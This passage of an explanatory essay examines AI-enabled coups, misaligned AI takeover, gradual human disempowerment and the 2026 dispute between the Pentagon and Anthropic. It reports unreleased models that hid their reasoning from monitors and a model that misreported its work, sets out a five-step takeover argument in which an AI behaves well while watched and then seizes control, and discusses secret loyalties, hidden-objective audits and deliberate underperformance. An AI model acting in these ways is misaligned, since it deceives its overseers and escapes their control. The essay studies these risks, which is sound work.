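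The restriction did not last long. By 12 June, the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest public and restricted models are the same underlying model, and vetted organisations get the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, as Axios reported in September in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), with only trusted testers at first getting the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model. So at least two companies now have such abilities, and each gives many outsiders some access to them.

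The US government can also overrule a company's choice of users. On 12 June, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to switch both off for every customer. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government later relented. It could use this power against a company that plotted against the state, but a president could also use it to get exclusive access for the government.

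### Stronger models inside the companies

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for programming and other work, and that the company had no plans to sell the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos. By November, the gap between internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

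This reporting is good evidence that insiders have much better AI than the public does. Its sources were anonymous, but an unreleased version of Claude had just helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anthropic said its staff used Model 2 heavily, and dozens of people knew enough about the newer models to talk to a journalist, so the reporting is not evidence that only a handful of executives have access to the models.

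Mills also reported that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Nobody could sensibly rely on such a model to stay loyal during a coup, but someone who wrongly believed they had fixed the problem might still try to use one.

Supporters of the proposal to keep the best models internal want safety, not power. But if companies adopted it, exclusive access would become normal practice, and a later executive with worse motives would inherit that access. An Anthropic spokesperson objected to the proposal for a different reason: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

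### Amodei's warning about his own industry

In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. After discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", in a passage that Axios quoted in *Anthropic's warning to the world*. AI companies own huge data centres, know better than anyone how to use the most capable models, and in some cases talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He feared they could "brainwash" those users, and said the governance of AI companies deserved a lot of scrutiny.

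In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a risk, which makes it more likely that he meant it. He still placed them fourth on his list, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI and other autocracies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* called that order curious. Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. There is not much evidence for either view, since nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind.

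### Rules, audits and several suppliers

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance what AI may not do. Forethought wants companies to put rules against helping with coups in their model specifications (the documents that describe how their models should behave) and in their contracts with governments. The rules would forbid AI to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems or bypass a company's security. Governments would promise not to use AI to benefit a political party, and would divide control of military AI so that no one person could command enough of it to seize power.

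Somebody then has to check that the models follow the rules. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An outside auditor therefore needs much more access than a customer has, and even that may not be enough if the company's AI is far more capable than the auditor's tools.

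Companies may not welcome such inspections. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

Sharing access to AI reduces any one group's advantage, but it can also put dangerous tools into more hands, so Forethought would vary access by ability. It would share AI that is good at strategy with almost everyone, and AI that is good at research with a company's employees and auditors. It would keep military research secret but have several government bodies oversee it. The risk of a coup is greatest when a single person or office has a dangerous ability and nobody else can see how they use it.

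Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one does is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier, but the chance that two or more do is 0.7%. Buying from several suppliers therefore makes it more likely that some systems are disloyal, but much less likely that most are. This is safer if the loyal systems would stop the disloyal ones, but may be more dangerous if they would do nothing, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. The suppliers also have to be independent, which they would not be if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

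Forethought accepts that a person powerful enough to attempt a coup might cancel all these safeguards first, but thinks they would still help. A government cannot change a contract without the other party's consent, and removing a legislature's right to information would alert the legislature. Many people who might seize power are also probably opportunists who would never form a plan without an easy chance.

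### Can an AI system refuse?

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it wants to preserve the check that human helpers provide. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press could still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

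Such a refusal could be stronger than a human one. In the plot with 100 helpers, if the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse, whereas a plotter who relies on people can dismiss one reluctant officer and look for another. But the same uniformity helps anyone who manages to change the model, because the change applies to every copy. Companies make versions with few safeguards for their own staff, and could train a more obedient successor. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining, because otherwise nobody could repair a model whose values had gone wrong. Claude may therefore decline to take part in a coup, but may not sabotage the training of a replacement that would take part. Refusal by AI works best while the company still needs many employees to train a new model, since those employees can also refuse.

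Outsiders may get past a model's refusals too. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that probably no company can make a model that resists every attempt to trick it. Forethought writes that many requests that would help a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security work, so it recommends that companies keep records and have people review them later.

Even a model that wants to obey the law needs some way of deciding what the law means when a president and a court disagree. Forethought considers three:

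- The model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which gives those people enormous power.
- It could follow a committee's interpretation, but then the committee could stage the coup.
- It could rely on its own reading of the text, and someone might find a loophole.

Forethought does not choose between these options. It most firmly recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone depends on the models.

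If an AI company refuses a customer's request, the customer can also turn to a competitor. When the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. Having several suppliers makes a government less vulnerable to a disloyal company, but it also helps officials attempting a coup get around a company's refusal.

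### Coups depend on what people expect

A sceptic may object that coups depend more on what soldiers expect to happen than on which side is stronger. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they support whichever side they expect to win. If an officer would suffer equally from backing a failed coup or resisting a successful one, and thinks a coup has a 60% chance of success, they do better to go along with it, even if they hate it. If most officers think the same, the coup succeeds. A company with very capable AI but no recognised claim to rule might never convince officers that its coup would succeed.

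A successful coup does not guarantee that the new regime can govern. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. He thinks advanced AI would change this because a ruler could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate.

That reply works only when machines can do most of the jobs a country depends on, including physical ones. Progress towards this is fast. On a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran, its Fable 5.2 model scored 65%, compared with 28% for the previous version. But controlling a simulated robot is much easier than keeping a power grid or an army supplied. Until machines can do most of these jobs, anyone who seizes power will need many people to cooperate afterwards.

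The objection is weaker in the case of an elected leader who gradually removes checks on their power. Such a leader already has legitimacy, and most officials expect to keep obeying, so the leader would not need AI to persuade anyone that a new ruler had won.

### Would rivals stop each other?

Arms manufacturers have supplied powerful weapons for generations without overthrowing the governments that buy them. Davidson attributes this to the weapons needing soldiers to operate them and to no single company making them all. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a runaway lead in AI could let one company make all the weapons. At present OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of broadly similar ability, so if one of them plotted a coup, the other two could use their AI to help the government detect and resist it.

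Close rivalry among AI developers can protect a country from a coup by an AI company, but it does much less to prevent one by a head of state, who doesn't need better AI than everyone else. If the government owns the military robots and decides whom they obey, a rival developer cannot install its own software on them. Military competition with another country may even help such a leader, since generals who fear falling behind have a reason to accept new systems before anyone has settled whose orders the systems should follow.

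Fear of the AI itself might also deter plotters. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that anyone who created a secretly loyal model should worry that it was really pursuing its own aims. If there were a 5% chance of that, a wealthy executive would be risking a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because companies already release models despite similar doubts. But he conceded that a plotter would have to spread the AI through the armed forces faster than its rivals, and that an executive who took the danger seriously would hesitate to do so.

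### When fear of a coup justifies taking control

Warnings about coups can become a reason to concentrate power. A president who believes a company is planning to take over has a reason to seize its models first, and the company's leaders may withhold those models if they believe the president is planning to take over. Either might be sincere, as OpenAI's founders seem to have been when they suspected first Hassabis and then Musk.

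Secrecy makes such claims hard to test. The government cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without explaining its security concern in detail, so Anthropic's customers could not judge whether the danger was real. A government that claimed to have uncovered a coup plot could also cite security as its reason for withholding evidence.

Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary, in which case it wants legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project. It is sensible to judge other remedies, too, by how much they depend on trusting one person. Giving auditors and legislators access to a company's models helps against a dangerous executive and does little harm if the president is the one with bad intentions, whereas handing the models to the president helps only if the president can be trusted.

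## Power passing from people to AI systems

Anyone who uses AI to seize a state has to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards rather than keep it. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and call a seizure of power by such a system an AI takeover. People could also lose power without any seizure if economies and governments came to run on AI and no longer needed human cooperation, a process called gradual disempowerment.

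### How a misaligned AI could take power

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover has five steps.

1. Developers build AI systems that can make long plans and carry them out better than people can.
2. Training rewards a system for behaviour that looks right, so the system may learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind.
3. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system with an unintended goal has a reason to acquire them.
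4. The system behaves well while people can still stop it, because they would retrain it if they discovered its goal.
5. When it expects to succeed, it takes control, and people cannot take it back.

The argument works only if all five steps are true. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach estimates of the danger that differ tenfold.

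Recent models provide some evidence for the earlier steps. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its own work, which its developers did not intend. Mills's sources described unreleased models that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them, as step 4 predicts. But a model can mislead its users about a programming task without planning to take power from them.

The later steps depend on what a system stands to gain. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when a takeover attempt would be rational for an AI. The AI would have to be able to plan, have goals that power would serve, and be in a situation where trying looked better than not trying. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to a system and a failed attempt is worth 0. An attempt is then rational only if its chance of success is above 10% when the system's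 normal work is worth 10, or above 90% when that work is worth 90. Developers could therefore make a takeover less likely without getting a system's goals exactly right, if the system could achieve most of those goals by ordinary means.

Rival AI systems of similar strength might also restrain each other, since none would be likely to win alone and each might gain more from trading with people. That protection would fail if one system pulled far ahead or if several cooperated.

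Davidson compares AI takeover with AI-enabled coups. Both begin with superhuman AI and end with that AI seizing power. In a coup, a small group directs the AI and keeps the power, while in a takeover the AI keeps it. The same skills in hacking, strategy and weapons design would be useful for either, so many of the same defences apply. An auditor checking whether an AI is secretly loyal to a chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended it to have.

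Someone who used AI to stage a coup could also give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power. They would have to let the AI control weapons and security systems, and could not ask many people to monitor it, because most of them would oppose the coup.

### Why institutions have served people

An AI system can gain power without taking it from anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, and treats whether AI systems would gain power and whether people would lose it as separate questions. If AI systems built new factories that made everyone richer, both people and AI systems could gain power.

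In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how people might lose out even if no AI ever tried to seize control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function.

- **The economy.** Companies need workers and pay them wages, and workers' spending then guides what companies produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies have less reason to pay people, and production follows whoever still has money. Managers may also leave decisions about hiring and investment to AI.
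- **The state.** The need for human cooperation that hinders coups also restrains ordinary governments. One that could raise money, fight and administer laws with AI would depend much less on its citizens' consent.
- **Culture.** Ideas used to spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. A community that gave up growing food would not last long enough to persuade many others. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, harmful ideas no longer have that limit.

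Changes in the economy, the state and public debate can speed each other up. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it, and a government that relies on those companies for revenue has a reason to agree. People who grow used to AI advice may see less harm in letting AI decide. Voters normally use the state to correct the economy, and public debate to correct the state, but these remedies become weaker if all three are shifting power to AI systems at the same time.

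*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. That claim is stronger than the research supports. Around the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in their political attitudes. The spiral could just as easily start in the economy, since a company can replace its staff with AI to save money without anyone's values changing first.

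### The cost of keeping people in charge

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company with 100 such employees at $50,000 each spends $5 million a year, while a rival that uses only AI spends $1 million. If the first company replaces 80 employees with AI and keeps 20 to supervise it, it spends $1.8 million, which is still 80% more than its rival.

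The 20 supervisors are worth keeping if they prevent mistakes that would cost more than the extra $800,000. As AI improves, they will find fewer mistakes, and they may begin to slow the system down or make its results worse. The company then has to dismiss them or lose customers. Drago and Laine expect this pressure to move up through companies, which will first hire fewer junior staff and then make managers redundant, until a few boards replace even the chief executive with AI. They accept that regulation, unions and cautious investors could slow the process.

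Armed forces face the same pressure if waiting for a human decision gives an enemy time to strike. Each contest resembles a race to the bottom, except that the rivals give up human control instead of safety standards. A national law requiring human supervisors in every company would remove the disadvantage among domestic companies, but foreign companies could still undercut them.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

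Drago and Laine argue that governments look after ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return on investment, usually through taxes, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the first reason once AI supplies the revenue. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

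A hypothetical country illustrates how the incentive changes. It taxes wages at 30%, and its schools account for a tenth of its workers' earnings.

| Per year | Before AI | After AI replaces most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $400 billion | $40 billion |
| Tax on wages | $120 billion | $12 billion |
| Tax on AI companies | None | $300 billion |
| Cost of schools | $10 billion | $10 billion |
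| Tax that results from schooling | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Schools' net effect on the budget | +$2 billion | −$8.8 billion |

The government is now 2.6 times richer, so it can afford the schools more easily. But the schools no longer pay for themselves, and an official who wanted more revenue would spend the $10 billion on data centres instead. Drago and Laine use the same reasoning to answer people who expect teaching to remain a human job because parents will prefer human teachers. Parents may well prefer them, but somebody still has to pay for the schools.

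Oil states show that governments in this position can behave very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share oil money when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers were fighting an armed rebellion when they began to expand public services. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters could insist on a share.

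A government's second reason for looking after people can therefore be enough on its own. Drago and Laine still expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state needs people to staff its army and offices. If machines could put down a rebellion, the fear of one, which seems to have helped Omanis, would disappear. Norwegians would stay protected as long as officials and soldiers, human or artificial, obeyed election results.

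The curse has not yet taken hold in the United States. In the 2024 fiscal year, the federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes and about 11% from taxes on companies. A large shift from the first source to the second would be an early sign of the curse.

### Ownership, votes and good advice

Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lose their wages can still have other income. People ultimately own today's companies and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, the owners receive all the income. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among wealthy people and officials rather than pass to AI. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, all of humanity losing power is about ten times less likely than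 either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Even if he is right, most people could still lose nearly all their influence, because most own little capital. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives on dividends or state payments would have no other income if those stopped. Both depend on a government that enforces property rights and keeps paying, and the intelligence curse gives it less reason to do either.

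Human owners' share of wealth could also shrink slowly. If all assets earn 10% a year and people spend half of that income, their wealth grows by 5% a year. An AI-run organisation with no human owner could reinvest everything and grow by 10%. If such organisations began with 1% of all wealth, they would have half of it after about 99 years. People's wealth would have grown more than 120-fold by then, but their share of the total would have fallen from 99% to just under half.

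This could happen only if the law let AI systems hold property for themselves. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replying to readers, expected the lack of legal rights for AI to be the first barrier to fall. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for such rights, because an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. That seems correct, so property rights for AI would need a political cause, such as widespread sympathy for AI systems.

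Formal ownership or office may not bring real control, however. In his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit observed that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in them. Officials could similarly end up approving whatever AI systems prepared. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. If that comparison is right, AI systems would also need to use or threaten force before officials became figureheads.

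AI might instead give people more control. Davidson imagines truthful AI advisers that warn leaders they are losing power and help them agree on a remedy, and AI representatives that protect each citizen's political interests. He thinks handing decisions to competent, well-aligned AI could be better than leaving them to selfish, badly informed people. Kulveit asks whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the institution, officials might simply approve its decisions, and if it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. The conference version of his paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, concludes that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

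Good advice would also do little for the company with 20 supervisors. Its managers know why they are losing customers, but they cannot solve the problem unless their rivals keep supervisors too. Davidson answers that governments can regulate companies, and that few enough countries lead in AI for them to reach an agreement. His case is therefore stronger where a few leaders can bargain with each other than where thousands of companies compete.

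### Would people let it happen?

A slow process gives people time to notice it and respond, which is one reason Davidson considers it less urgent than a coup or a takeover. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar criticism from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. They can also react to something before it happens, as bank customers do when they withdraw their money because of a rumour that the bank will fail.

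Jedlička is right that a forecast without strikes, protests or new political parties is incomplete. But some forms of resistance work only while people are needed. A strike, for example, would do little harm to an employer who had already replaced the strikers with AI. People would therefore have the most influence early on, when the danger was still hard to see. Jedlička also does not expect a smooth correction. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause sudden upheaval, perhaps before the technology itself does.

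Gradual disempowerment could also make a takeover easier. The author who discussed AI rights thinks disempowerment raises the risk of takeover much as racing does. A misaligned system would have less left to seize if AI already ran the factories, the banks and the army.

### What researchers have measured

So far, researchers have better data on individuals than on institutions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give someone false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 100,000 such conversations.

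Some people asked Claude to write every message in a romantic relationship, apparently sent them almost unchanged, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted this and felt the messages had not really been their own. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues warn that the rise could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually could not see what people did after a conversation.

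Users rated these conversations higher than average. This result is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because a company that trains its models to please users may teach the models to take over people's judgement. But it does not show that economies or governments need people less. Two of the four researchers, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had reason to look for this connection, although they report the low rates plainly.

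### Whether this is concentrated power

A misaligned AI that had taken over would be an extreme case of concentrated power, with one holder and no checks. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event.

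| | Coup using AI | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends it | A person or small group | An AI system | Nobody |
| Who ends up with power | The plotters | The AI system and its copies | Many AI systems, or the few people who still control them |
| What has to go wrong | AI obeys illegitimate orders | Training produces the wrong goals | Institutions stop needing people |

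Whether a shift of power from people to AI systems counts as concentration depends partly on how one counts the systems. Ten million systems running an economy might be copies of only five models. If the copies of each model behave alike, it makes more sense to count five holders of power than ten million. If one company can change all the copies with an update, the company may be the real holder. But if the systems have different goals and compete with one another, power is widely spread among them even though people have lost it, and "exclusion" would be a more accurate word than "concentration".

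*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic way to restore it. A society that leaves most decisions to AI but could still reverse them does not meet this definition, so the number of decisions AI makes matters less than whether people can regain their influence.

### A human ruler or an AI ruler

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson tentatively argues that some human rulers could be worse than AI, though many people assume otherwise. His reasons are that current AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and that developers can monitor and reward AI behaviour far more closely than evolution or society does with humans.

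The values of the average AI matter less than those of an AI that would seize power. In a hypothetical example, values are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Among the AI systems developers might build, 70% score 90 and 30% score 10. Among people, 70% score 60 and 30% score 30. The average is 66 for AI systems and 51 for people. If only those scoring below 50 would seize power, an AI ruler would score 10 and a human ruler 30. AI systems have better values on average in this example, but an AI ruler would be worse than a human one because values vary more among AI systems than among people.

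Davidson thinks this overstates the problem with AI. An AI system may seize power mainly because it is unwilling to accept human control, and such a system could still care about human welfare. A person who seized a country would probably be unusually ruthless and might be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the ruler could avoid many of them by following AI advice.

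His case rests heavily on AI models staying as kind as they seem today. He acknowledges that developers increasingly train them on automated tasks that reward success and efficiency. A system shaped mainly by such tasks could use the world's resources for something of no value to people, even if it wasn't cruel. A human ruler would probably at least want friendship, pleasure and other people to exist. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

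Ranking the two dangers matters most when a safeguard against one increases the other. Training an AI to obey its owner in everything makes it less likely to take power for itself but more useful to an owner who wants to take power. Training it to refuse illegitimate orders can have the opposite effects.

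## Government control of frontier AI

AI developers usually decide which requests their models refuse and which uses they prohibit. When the customer is a government, those decisions limit what it can do with the model, and officials may object. The US government and Anthropic fought over such limits in 2026. Some politicians and researchers would go further and replace the competing companies with a single project, which would leave no outside developer to refuse a government's requests.

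### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of what happened next. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed.

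Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but ban its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the request a general policy in a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) presented as a plan for "Military AI Dominance". He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported.

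Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, an objection that might not apply to better models. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" offered too little protection. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of each person's life, while few officials would have time to read them all.

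Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

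The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that night. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. But the next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

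Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| Measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ended all federal use of Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Barred them from any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence | Unlawful (California, August) |
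| Designation under a 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, September) |

Judge Lin had already suspended the first three measures in March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In her August ruling, she noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, the company cannot see how the military uses it, alter it or switch it off. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids.

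The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might do to Claude before delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear has some basis, since a developer could train a model to underperform at tasks it disapproves of, much as it could build in a secret loyalty. But any supplier could do that. The government's best reply is that Anthropic had announced which military uses it opposed, which gave it a motive that other suppliers had not shown. Still, a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The fear supports testing every supplier's models more than it supports excluding one supplier.

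On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

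Winning in court might not bring the Pentagon back as an Anthropic customer. Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude. Other officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

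### Who restrained whom

Anthropic had less power over the military than Hegseth suggested when he accused it of trying to "seize veto power". Its two limits were only promises in a contract, which it could not check or enforce by technical means. It could only refuse to sell and explain why. Doing so made public a disagreement about surveillance and weapons that might otherwise have stayed in private emails, but it did not stop the government from getting AI elsewhere.

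Even so, there is a reasonable case against letting a supplier set such limits. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a company it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack cannot wait for that call to be answered, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is not an elected official.

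These are good reasons for the government to buy from someone else, but they do not justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

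The size of the penalty matters because other companies were watching. Losing the Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. A large company can afford to lose one contract over a principle, but few would risk losing every customer that also works for the military. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but trade associations representing other contractors also told the California court that they feared similar treatment.

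OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which would support Judge Lin's finding of retaliation. If Amodei was right, OpenAI's agreement stated these limits but did not effectively impose them.

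Under either account, competition made it easier for the government to replace a company that refused. A refusal prevents a use only if every capable supplier refuses. If four suppliers each independently have a 70% chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all four refuse is 24%.

Employees of rival AI companies may be less divided than the companies themselves. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case while their employers were competing for its government work. If many employees across these companies also refused to work on a particular use of AI, the government could not get around their refusal by changing suppliers.

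A law could do more than companies or their staff can. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply to every supplier, and "any lawful use" would no longer include such surveillance. The law would also address Hegseth's complaint that unelected executives were making decisions that belong to the public's representatives.

### Proposals for a single project

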